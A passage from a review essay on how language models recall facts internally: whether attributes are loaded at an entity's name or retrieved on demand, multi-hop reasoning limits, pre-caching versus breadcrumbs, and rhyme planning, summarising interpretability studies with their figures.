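The patch might still carry only a general marker for 2010, which later layers combine with Ronaldo's identity to find the club. To test this, the researchers calculated the average shift in the state at the name between the same two years for other entities. They added this shift to the state for the second year and blocked every position in the query from reading the year directly. The true state for the first year recovered 24 to 38 percent of the difference in scores between the two prompts, depending on the model. The average shift recovered at most 10 percent.

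Most of the change that the year makes to the state at the name is therefore specific to the entity. This is good evidence of early loading, since the model has combined the person and the year before it reads the relation. It doesn't quite prove that the state contains "Real Madrid", because a special code for "Ronaldo in 2010" that later weights still have to turn into a club would give the same result.

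The relation then affects how the final position reads this state. In every layer, changing the relation shifted attention to the name from some heads to others, much more than changing the year did. The researchers selected the 10 percent of heads whose attention to the name depended most on the relation and removed what those heads read from the name. This changed the top answer in 52 to 67 percent of prompts, compared with 8 to 12 percent for similar heads chosen at random. The question seems to control extraction more strongly here than Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B.

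### A second route for the same year

The final position can also receive information directly from the year, without going through the name. To isolate this route, the researchers replaced what the final position received directly from the year in one prompt with what it received in the other. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference in scores, but almost none when the MLP outputs at the final position were held at their original values. The preference for the right answer appeared only in the upper layers.

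This step looks more like on-demand retrieval. The MLPs act after the relation has arrived and, unlike those in Pythia, promote a particular answer. They might be looking up the club from Ronaldo's identity, the year and the relation, or selecting among several clubs that attention heads have already brought from the name.

The researchers then controlled which positions could read the year. They measured the gain in the correct answer's lead over an answer from another year, compared with a run in which no later position could read the year. If the two routes work independently, their gains should add up:

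$$G_{\text{name}} + G_{\text{final}} = G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5 percent of the joint gain in three models and 7 percent below it in the DeepSeek model. Both routes helped in 73 to 82 percent of the cases where at least one did. The share fell to 42 to 66 percent when the researchers ignored small gains. Disrupting the route through the name did not make the direct route measurably stronger, so the direct route does not seem to be a backup that switches on after damage.

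How much each route contributes depends on the kind of fact. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 percent of the combined gain for the office a person held, about half for an employer, and only 20 to 46 percent for an athlete's team. The four models tended to agree on which facts relied more on which route. So even a single model may load some kinds of facts early more than others.

These results are evidence against the model loading a fixed bundle of facts, because the information it has at Ronaldo's name depends on the text before it. But they don't show that a question has the same effect as a year. A year can update many of a person's attributes without making any of them irrelevant, whereas "the mother tongue of" makes nearly all of them irrelevant. A model might adjust the facts in its bundle to fit 2010 and still load the whole bundle after "the mother tongue of".

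The solved examples may also have influenced the result. Each one contained a year, so the prompt already indicated that the date would matter before the model reached the name. The researchers did not test prompts with the year after the name because, when the answer has to come last, this order requires a different construction or an unusual sentence in English. They suggest testing a language in which both orders are natural.

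### The same fact in different question formats

If a model loaded one bundle of facts and used it for every later question, the same weights should matter however someone asks for a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements and other formats. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a search to find a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed for that combination but not for others.

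Their main example used countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Removing the set of components selected for one combination of fact and format lowered accuracy on that combination by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. The researchers also replaced the country's name with meaningless placeholder text and copied in the selected components' activations from an unaltered run. This restored 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy. They found similar sets of components in two other models and for four other relations.

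If every format depended on a single group of neurons that writes "French" at "France", removing those neurons should damage the answer in every format. Removing a general mechanism for multiple-choice questions should damage the answers for every country. Removing the sets that Elhelo and colleagues found had neither effect, so some parameters matter for one fact mainly when the question has a particular form.

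This doesn't rule out a shared bundle, because the search could not have found one. It penalised any set that affected other formats, and it excluded components already chosen for the same fact in another format. All formats could still share other parameters, and in some formats, removing the selected set left most of the accuracy intact.

The method also removes components at every position, so it can't show whether they act at the name or later. In a question such as "What is the official language of France?", the format is clear before the name appears, and the model could load the fact differently depending on that format. Or it could load "French" the same way every time and use different heads to extract it. Some heads store their own links between entities and attributes, and if the format determines when they are active, they could be specific to both a fact and a format.

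Elhelo and colleagues also followed 230 facts through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. In 47.9 percent of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in another, it still couldn't retrieve that fact in the second format. Facts that the model could produce in its own words usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only recognise among given options. Separate storage would explain this, but so might a weakly loaded attribute, if it is enough for choosing from four answers but not for producing the answer unaided.

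When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they relied less on the parameters for the question's format. In Gemma-2-9B, removing those parameters reduced accuracy on landmarks' countries by 20 to 72 percent for direct answers and by 12 to 30 percent with written reasoning. Removing the parameters for another format reduced accuracy more with reasoning (11 to 31 percent) than for direct answers (at most 8 percent). Written reasoning seems to give a model more chances to retrieve the fact, using weights that the original question would hardly have used.

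## What do questions that need two facts in sequence show about timing?

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Unless it has learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, it can't look up the second fact until it has the result of the first. Researchers can therefore search the hidden states for both "Texas" and "Austin" to see where each appears and in what order.

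If models load facts when an entity is named, the hidden state at "Dallas" should contain "Texas", since that is one of the best-known facts about the city. It is less likely to contain "Austin", the state capital, because it can't hold every attribute of every entity related to Dallas. So even a model that loads single facts at the name will usually need the question before it can retrieve the second fact.

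Much of the research uses questions that put the relation before the entity, as in "the state containing Dallas". A model could then look up the state as soon as it reads "Dallas", so finding "Texas" at that word wouldn't rule out on-demand retrieval. "Dallas's state's capital is" would be a better test because the city comes before the request for its state.

### Where the intermediate answer appears

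Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the Dallas question to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graphs trace how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They could also manipulate the Texas step, which is better evidence that the model uses it than a readout alone. This supports the order of the steps in one example, but "Texas" would come before "Austin" whether the model loads facts when an entity is named or looks them up when a question requires them.

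In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same order in six LLaMA and Pythia models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They generated 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer with a part missing. For example, they dropped the question above for any model that completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

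They had each model put its hidden states into words with Patchscopes, which Hochman and colleagues also used. At the last token of "Imagine", this produced the intermediate entity in 46 to 75 percent of the questions the models answered correctly. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model | Number of layers | Intermediate entity at "Imagine", correct answers | Intermediate entity at "Imagine", wrong answers | Answer at the final position, correct answers |
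|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, "John Lennon" appears at "Imagine" before "Yoko Ono" appears at "is", as we would expect if the model takes the two steps in sequence. But the model had already read "the performer of" when it reached "Imagine", so this doesn't show that it would have loaded "John Lennon" without being asked.

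The second step looks more like a lookup at the final position. In all six models, MLPs at that position ranked the predicted word first more often than attention did. For correct answers in LLaMA 2 13B, MLPs did so in 68.5 percent of cases and attention in 28.8 percent. For single facts in GPT-2, however, Geva and colleagues found that attention delivered the answer more often than the MLPs did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ as well as the questions.

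The steps may also overlap. "John Lennon" often became readable at the final position too, but in three of the models it did so later, on average, than "Yoko Ono". Part of the second lookup might therefore take place before the final position. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, which could also explain the difference.

### Running out of layers

A model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose the weights that map Texas to Austin are in layers 8 to 14 of a 32-layer model. Those layers can use "Texas" if it reaches the final position at layer 7, but if it arrives at layer 20, they have already run, and the remaining layers may not contain the fact.

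Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions where a model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They took the hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This allows the earlier layers to process a result that had first appeared after them. Back-patching, as this method is called, corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

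Those figures are upper limits, because a repair counted if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, and nobody would know in advance which one to use. Running the same search with unrelated states would show how many repairs come from trying so many pairs. Still, many models had the facts they needed and could use them when a result from a late layer was copied back into an earlier one.

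The timing of the first step is a less convincing explanation for the failures. If the model failed because it found "John Lennon" too late, the intermediate entity should appear later when the model answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. It clearly does in LLaMA 3 8B, but LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B show small differences in the opposite direction. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching worked better at the final position than at the end of the first step, so the second lookup may be the weaker step.

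*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that successive lookups require additional layers. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three or four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the researchers offer a theoretical explanation for why it must.

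### When the name comes first

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where nothing before the name hints at the question. It first studied single facts in Llama 2 7B and found that the model's state at the name did not favour the correct relative over a competing one, such as Mozart's mother Maria over his father Leopold. The difference emerged later, at the relation words and the final position.

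Yu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers extract features of Mozart that contain both "Maria" and "Leopold", and that later layers select between them. This fits early loading, although the two names would also score equally if the state contained neither. In their account, the lower layers store associations from a name to its features, and the later layers store what those features mean in combination with a relation.

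For two-step questions about people, the correct answer scored highest of three candidates in 52.3 percent of cases, and the intermediate entity did in 42.4 percent. In the remaining 5.3 percent, the top candidate came from applying the second relation to the original person, such as Mozart's own wife, Constanze. Most errors therefore came from stopping after the first step.

The state at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and its upper layers favour "Maria" in both. This position influenced the output more strongly in the failed questions. When the final position reads "Maria" from it at about layer 28, only layers 28 to 31 remain to find her husband. Those layers do raise the score for "Leopold", but the same information raises the score for "Maria" even more. Yu and colleagues agree only partly with Biran and colleagues, because the second lookup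 does begin but the intermediate answer still scores higher.

This shows a limit to how much early loading can help with a two-step question. Even if the model has loaded "Maria" at "Mozart", it has no signal to look her up next until it reads "mother". It then needs more layers to select her, and by that point the layers best suited to looking up facts about her may have already run.

The example also has a shortcut. Leopold is Mozart's father, so a model that has loaded the names of Mozart's family could answer "Leopold" without using any fact about Maria. Filters that drop one part of the question wouldn't catch this, because "Mozart's spouse" leads to Constanze. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) uses a stricter test that excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models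 could still combine 80 percent of facts when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year.

Selective loading could explain part of that gap. Rohweder and colleagues usually found that a city's country was already represented at the city's name, which leaves more layers for the second step. But training data also contains many more facts about France than about 1843, so the second step may be easier for countries than for years.

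Yu and colleagues also built "back attention", which lets a low layer read states from higher layers, then runs the model again with that information added. Adding it at layer 6 raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two-step questions from 8.8 to 42.7 percent. In the Mozart example, the final position drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where "Maria" should be.

Some of the gain may come from training the added component on this kind of question, since the original model didn't receive that training. An arithmetic test in an older Llama model gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained the same component at different layers. Accuracy peaked at 93.2 percent with the component at layer 6 and fell steadily as they moved it higher, where fewer layers remained to use the result.

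### Entities that a model recognises late

Vision-language models provide a natural experiment on what happens when a model recognises an entity late. Many of them combine a language model with an image encoder, whose output takes up positions in the prompt alongside the words. The language model's lower layers may be unable to interpret that output, so the model recognises the Perito Moreno Glacier in a photograph only in its middle layers. When it reads the glacier's name instead, the lower layers can already look up facts such as its country.

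Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared how well 14 vision-language models answered the same kind of question from an image and from text. For models built on an existing language model, the original language model answered the text version. They kept only questions where the vision-language model could name the entity in the image. Even so, 11 of the 14 did worse with images. Four models from the LLaVA family lost 36 to 44 percent of their accuracy, while Gemma 3 12B lost none.

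They then examined five models more closely. When the underlying language models read a name, early layers at that name and later layers at the final position both contributed to the answer. When three LLaVA models saw an image instead, only the later layers at the final position contributed. In these three models, linear probes could identify the object reliably only from the middle to late layers. In Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little accuracy, probes could do so from the earliest layers. The probes read the positions of the question's words, so they show when information about the object reached those positions, which may be later than when the model recognised the object.

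To test whether the early lookup was the missing part, Venhoff and colleagues selected questions that the language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model didn't. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLPs at the entity's name into early layers of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35 percent of the answers on average, compared with 16 percent when they inserted the same outputs at random positions and 13 percent with back-patching.

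The result supports their explanation, but the margin over random positions probably overstates how strongly. They chose where to insert the outputs by estimating which position would push the model towards the language model's answer, which was the correct one. The outputs might also identify the glacier clearly rather than supply "Argentina". The LLaVA model would then still look up the country, but with more layers left to do so.

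Despite recognizing entities late, the LLaVA models still answered more than half as many questions correctly from images as the language models did from text. If facts were available only through the early layers at a name, we would expect a larger drop. Late layers can probably look up some facts, although image training also changed the models' weights and a few answers may be guesses.

### Changing a concept and asking for different facts

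Another approach is to change the entity inside the model and see whether its attributes change too. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They identified a direction in the hidden state for each word in the vocabulary. To find it, they measured across a thousand texts how small changes to the state affect the chance that the model will write that word now or later. They could then exchange France for China by swapping how strongly the state pointed in those two directions, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

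They applied the same swap to prompts asking for France's capital, most widely spoken language and continent. The model gave the capital, language and continent of China. If it had already loaded "Paris", "French" and "Europe" as separate attributes, these should mostly have survived the swap. This suggests that the model derives each fact from the concept when the fact is needed.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap changed the top answer to the matching one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. It failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in its direction. Some swaps might also have failed because the model had already loaded the attribute separately.

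The direction for a concept might contain its attributes, so that swapping in "China" also swaps in some of "Beijing". Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps succeeded in 54 to 70 percent of trials, depending on the model. These concept swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than direct swaps of the answers. If swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contained "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

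The experiments therefore favour the view that the model uses a concept to look up attributes, rather than loading a fixed bundle of them in the lowest layers. They don't show where in the text the lookup happens, because the swap covered every position over a band of middle layers. In "most people in France speak", the upper layers at "France" could use the swapped concept to load "Chinese" before the model reads "speak". Swapping the concept only at the name in one test, and only at the final position in another, would help distinguish this early loading from on-demand retrieval.

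### Arithmetic that waits for the final position

*All for One* found that a model doesn't need to solve "42 + 20 − 15" in the same way as the question about *Imagine*, which would mean working out 62 at "20" and subtracting 15 later. The study replaced the states in the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B with averages from many sums. The average at "20" came from other sums with 20 in that place, so it kept the value 20 but contained no information about 42.

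In the next two layers, only the final position could read the other numbers, and after that it had to finish the calculation without reading them again. This restricted model still correctly answered 99.5 percent of the three-number sums that the full model got right. The model therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers before the final position. In the same model, Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate entity at layer 9 on average, well before the layers where the final position had to read the other numbers.

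The difference may come from what each first step requires. An early MLP can respond to the name "Imagine" with stored facts about the song, whereas the sum 62 depends on two numbers at different positions. But the arithmetic result is narrow. The restricted model got almost nothing right on simple word problems or Python code, and under similar restrictions Pythia and GPT-J kept only 62 and 65 percent, respectively, of their correct answers for adding two numbers. The full model might also calculate partial sums that it doesn't need.

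### Writing the intermediate answer down

Once a model has written "Texas", the word is a new token with its own position, where processing starts at the first layer. Every layer can then use "Texas" for the second step, including layers that would have run too early if it had stayed in a late hidden state. The rest of the question is an ordinary request for the capital of Texas.

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, explain why writing has this effect. Attention only passes information to higher layers, so a result from the top layers can return to the bottom ones only through the token that the model writes. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, which is enough for "Texas" but not for everything else in the hidden state.

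Written reasoning also helped most of the vision-language models. When Venhoff and colleagues let the models describe the entity before answering, Pixtral-12B improved from 36 to 48 percent and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28 to 37 percent, though LLaVA-1.5-7B became slightly worse. The language model underlying LLaVA-1.5-13B gained only one point, which fits the idea that writing the name gives a model another chance to do the early lookup when it recognised the entity late.

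Some facts seem very hard to combine without written steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could recall each one perfectly, but did no better than chance when they had to combine two without writing out the intermediate step. This could be because the models look the facts up at the final position. Nief and colleagues found that some models can retrieve newly learned facts there, and if a fact first appears there in a late layer, few layers remain for a second lookup.

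More recent models can answer more of these questions without writing out intermediate steps. In *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested large commercial models on facts they had already learned, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. These models may have more layers, load more facts early or have learned more direct links, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

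Tirosh and colleagues tried to get the benefit of writing without limiting the model to one token. Their design feeds a condensed version of the model's predictions back to the first layer with each new token. They tested it on tracking a series of rearrangements of five objects. A two-layer model with this feedback could follow twelve rearrangements, while an ordinary one could follow only six, even with eight times as much training.

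## Is early loading preparation, or a by-product of predicting the next word?

Suppose a model has loaded "basketball" by the end of the name "Michael Jordan". This might help it predict a later word, such as the answer to a question about his sport. It might also help it predict the very next word, because "scored" is more likely after a basketball player's name than after a chancellor's. If the model loaded "basketball" to predict the next word, it would be reusing that information when it later answered a question about his sport.

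In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named these two explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to its prediction there but useful for later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help the current prediction are also the ones that most help later predictions. Both definitions only compare how much a feature improves the prediction at its own position with how much it improves later ones, so neither requires the model to intend anything.

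### How a later word shapes an earlier state

During training, a model predicts the next token at every position. The less probability it gives the correct token, the higher the loss at that position, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. In the seven-token example from the start, the model has to predict "'s" at position 3 ("kel") and "German" at position 7 ("is"). The loss at position 7 also depends on the state at position 3, because attention carries information from "kel" to "is".

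If h is a hidden state at "kel" and $L_j$ is the loss at position j, a small change to h affects the total loss by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L_3}{\partial h} + \sum_{j=4}^{7} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h}$$

The first term measures present use, here the change's effect on the prediction of "'s", and the sum measures future use. Training passes both back to the weights that produced h. If a trace of "German" at "kel" makes the right answer more likely four positions later, training strengthens the weights that put it there, even if the trace doesn't help predict "'s".

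Predicting most texts about Merkel doesn't require her mother tongue, but training minimises the average loss over all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loading "German" raises the loss on the next token by 0.001 in every text and lowers a later loss by 0.5 in one text out of a hundred. The later reduction averages 0.005 per text, five times the increase, so training would favour loading it.

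Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which removes the future term. Later positions can still attend to "kel" and learn to use its state, but their losses no longer influence that state. A model trained this way loads an attribute only if that helps it predict next tokens somewhere in its training data. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

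### Training without the future term

Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The correct output is the current number when the switch is off and a sum over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number is therefore never useful at its own position, and becomes useful later only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

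A two-layer model could wait until the switch is on and then calculate ten sines in one layer, which is hard, or it could calculate each sine as the number arrives and add them up later. The ordinary models calculated each sine as the number arrived. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the state after the first layer, which a linear probe can't calculate from the number itself. The myopic models did far worse. The table gives the errors, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

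| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The first row is the closest to factual recall. When the switch is on 1 percent of the time, there is about a 90 percent chance that the model will never need a given sine, yet it still learned to calculate them through ordinary training. A model could likewise learn to load attributes that most texts never mention. But in this task, the later position had too few layers to do the whole calculation. Nief and colleagues swapped weights between models and showed that some models can look up a fact at the final position, so there is less benefit to loading it at the name.

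On ordinary text, the gap between the ordinary and myopic models was small. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, while a third model that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later words. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier context, and fell behind as the text went on.

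Wu and colleagues also estimated how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next word because its computation at each position also helps later predictions. They trained another model that read the ordinary model's states at earlier positions but only had to make the prediction at its own position. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They conclude that models of this size rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

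This doesn't rule out pre-caching of facts about entities, because the gap is an average over all tokens and few tokens are answers to factual questions. If one token in 200 depended on a loaded attribute, and pre-caching cut the loss on that token by 2, the average loss would change by only 0.01, much less than the gap of 0.12.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They consider pre-caching no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the size of the model that Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied. However, these models started from checkpoints that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The measured gap could therefore be too small, if some pre-cached features survived the short myopic training, or too large, if that training disrupted features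 that the model had no time to replace.

### Features with no use for the next word

A model applies the same weights at "kel" as at every other position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies this as a third reason why a model might compute something it doesn't need for the next word, and calls it circuit sharing. If a feature is useful at one position, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and those weights may then compute it at positions where it has no use.

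Early loading could be a by-product of on-demand retrieval, because a model uses the same MLP weights at every token position. Suppose training teaches an MLP to produce "German" at "is", where the model needs it to predict the next word. If that MLP responds to Merkel's identity alone, it will also produce "German" at "kel" in the same layer, whether or not a question follows. An MLP that also requires the relation, as in toy model B, wouldn't do this.

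Myopic training leaves sharing in place, so Rofin and colleagues developed a way to separate all three sources. They train a model and use a linear probe to find the direction w that represents a feature. They then repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measure how far the feature is from its final form:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2$$

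Here $r_\theta$ is the hidden state of the model in training, $r_{\theta^*}$ is the same state in the finished model, and the brackets measure how strongly a state points in direction w. The researchers split each weight update into three parts. One comes from the loss at the state's own position, another from the losses at later positions that read the state, and the third from everything that doesn't pass through the state. They calculate how much each part reduces R and add up the results over all of training.

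The method was tested on two toy tasks. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens, so nothing the model computes about them helps it predict the next one. In the harder task, the model must then produce the tokens that most often followed an "A". To do this, it must mark each token that comes after an "A" and read those marks later. The ordinary model got the first output right 99 percent of the time, and the myopic model 76 percent. In the easier task, which only asks for the most frequent token so far, the myopic model did as well as the ordinary one. A single attention layer is enough for that task, so the model doesn't need to prepare anything in advance.

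In the next test, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, then looked for the state of each square in the model's hidden states. They counted a piece as useful for the next prediction if changing its colour would change which moves are legal. The table shows 95 percent confidence intervals for how much each source contributed, where a positive number means the source helped the feature develop.

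| Source of the training signal | Pieces that affect the next move | Pieces that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the same position | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predictions at later positions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For pieces with no effect on the next move, the current prediction made no clear contribution. Later predictions contributed something, and shared weights probably contributed more. These results come from one training run, but they suggest that information useless for predicting the next word isn't always preparation for later ones. An attribute loaded at a name could also be a result of shared weights.

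Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. They examined three features of each token: its part of speech, its grammatical role and how far into the original story it came. The excerpts began at random points, so the models had to infer story position from the content. The grammatical features developed mainly because they helped the current prediction. But in the two middle layers, later predictions contributed more than the current one to the representation of story position.

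The myopic versions of these models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. That gap is much larger than in GPT-2, although these models are tiny and the methods differ. Wu and colleagues cut the training signal at the hidden state, so later losses can still train the weights that turn an earlier state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it after the keys and values, so later losses can't train those weights through earlier keys and values. A myopic model trained with Wu and colleagues' method could therefore still learn from later answers to link Merkel to "German" in an attention head's value weights, but one trained with Rofin and colleagues' method could not. Part of the larger gap may come from this weaker attention rather than from a lack of preparation in the hidden states.

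### Future use in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues examined the finished model instead. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of more interpretable parts. They removed one feature at a time at a single position i and measured how much the model's predictions changed there and over roughly the next ten tokens. Their score is

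$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

where $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token j. A score above 1 means that removing the feature changes the later predictions more, in total, than it changes the next one. The researchers show that near the end of training, Q approximates the ratio between the pre-cached and direct contributions to a feature.

The scores of the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. Ten features from around the peak of the distribution all scored below 1, so each mainly affected the next word. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of a text were unusually common at both extremes. Most of the ten highest-scoring features concern code and software, and none concerns people or places.

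Rofin and colleagues then tested whether the features with high Q are the ones that reveal upcoming words. They trained linear maps to predict words up to five tokens further ahead from a hidden state, and checked which features each map relied on. The maps aligned less closely with high-Q features than with features that mainly served the current prediction. They call this strong evidence that future words can be read from a hidden state because of breadcrumbs.

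That conclusion seems reasonable for ordinary upcoming words, but the test would probably miss attributes loaded for a possible question. Knowing Merkel's mother tongue would do little to help a linear map predict the word three tokens after her name, because that word is rarely "German". The attribute would matter only in the few texts where a question requires it, and its distance from her name would vary. It could therefore be very useful in those texts and still contribute almost nothing to the map.

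### Rhymes and routes

Some of the best evidence of preparation comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also gave that model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model often ended the line with "habit", and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

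The next word after the line break is "His", which fits either ending, so the "rabbit" feature helps little in predicting that word and a good deal in predicting later ones. This shows how the trained model uses the feature, but not whether losses on later words produced it during training, since nobody compared Haiku with a myopic version.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the Plan?* (2026). They distinguish forward planning, where an earlier state represents something about a later word, from backward planning, where that representation influences the words in between. To change the rhyme, they took the average difference between states from lines with one rhyme and states from lines with another, and added it to the state at a single position near the end of the first line. In nearly every model, this produced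 the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

One test for backward planning took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and had the model finish them. In every model, the new ending matched the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the remaining words in the second line lead up to the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also used questions whose answer takes either "a" or "an", such as "an elephant". Changing the model's state at the end of the question could change both the answer and the words leading up to it. The two explanations can overlap here, because the model needs to know something about the noun to choose the article. A representation of "elephant" therefore helps the model choose "an" before it writes "elephant".

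Changing the state at the last word of the first line has the same weakness as patching Anna's state with Ben's. Replacing "fright" with "fear" will change the ending even if the model computes the rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending to the last word of the first. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the line break separately in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models of all three families, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the state at the line break than from the state at the first word of the second line.

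But copying the state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme changed the ending in only one model, Gemma 3 27B, which produced the new rhyme 63 percent of the time at the best layer. In the other 13 models, copying the state had almost no effect, while changing the last word of the first line usually changed the ending. Those models evidently get the rhyme from that word when they produce the ending, rather than from what probes can read at the line break.

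In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, which reproduced about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing the MLP outputs there had no effect. This suggests that the model copies the sound to the line break, and it may do so before choosing a particular word. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the other models is large.

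Ma and Rui also probed ordinary text for the word eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the line break to the rhyme in the poems. The probes did no better than guessing common words, so models don't represent every upcoming word this far in advance.

The task also affects how far ahead a model's hidden states carry information about its outputs. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on sentences from an artificial grammar and on finding routes through networks of numbered points. They used a separate neural network to sort the hidden states into a limited set of codes, then measured how much information the prompt's codes carried about the codes for later outputs. For the grammar, this information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level ten tokens after the first. For routes, it stayed high and was sometimes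 greater for the second intermediate point than for the first.

In the route task, the first token of every answer is the same starting point, which requires no search. Working on the rest of the route before that token therefore does not help predict it. However, the codes summarise states at all positions of the prompt, and the prompt lists every connection, so some of the shared information may be the input itself rather than work on the route.

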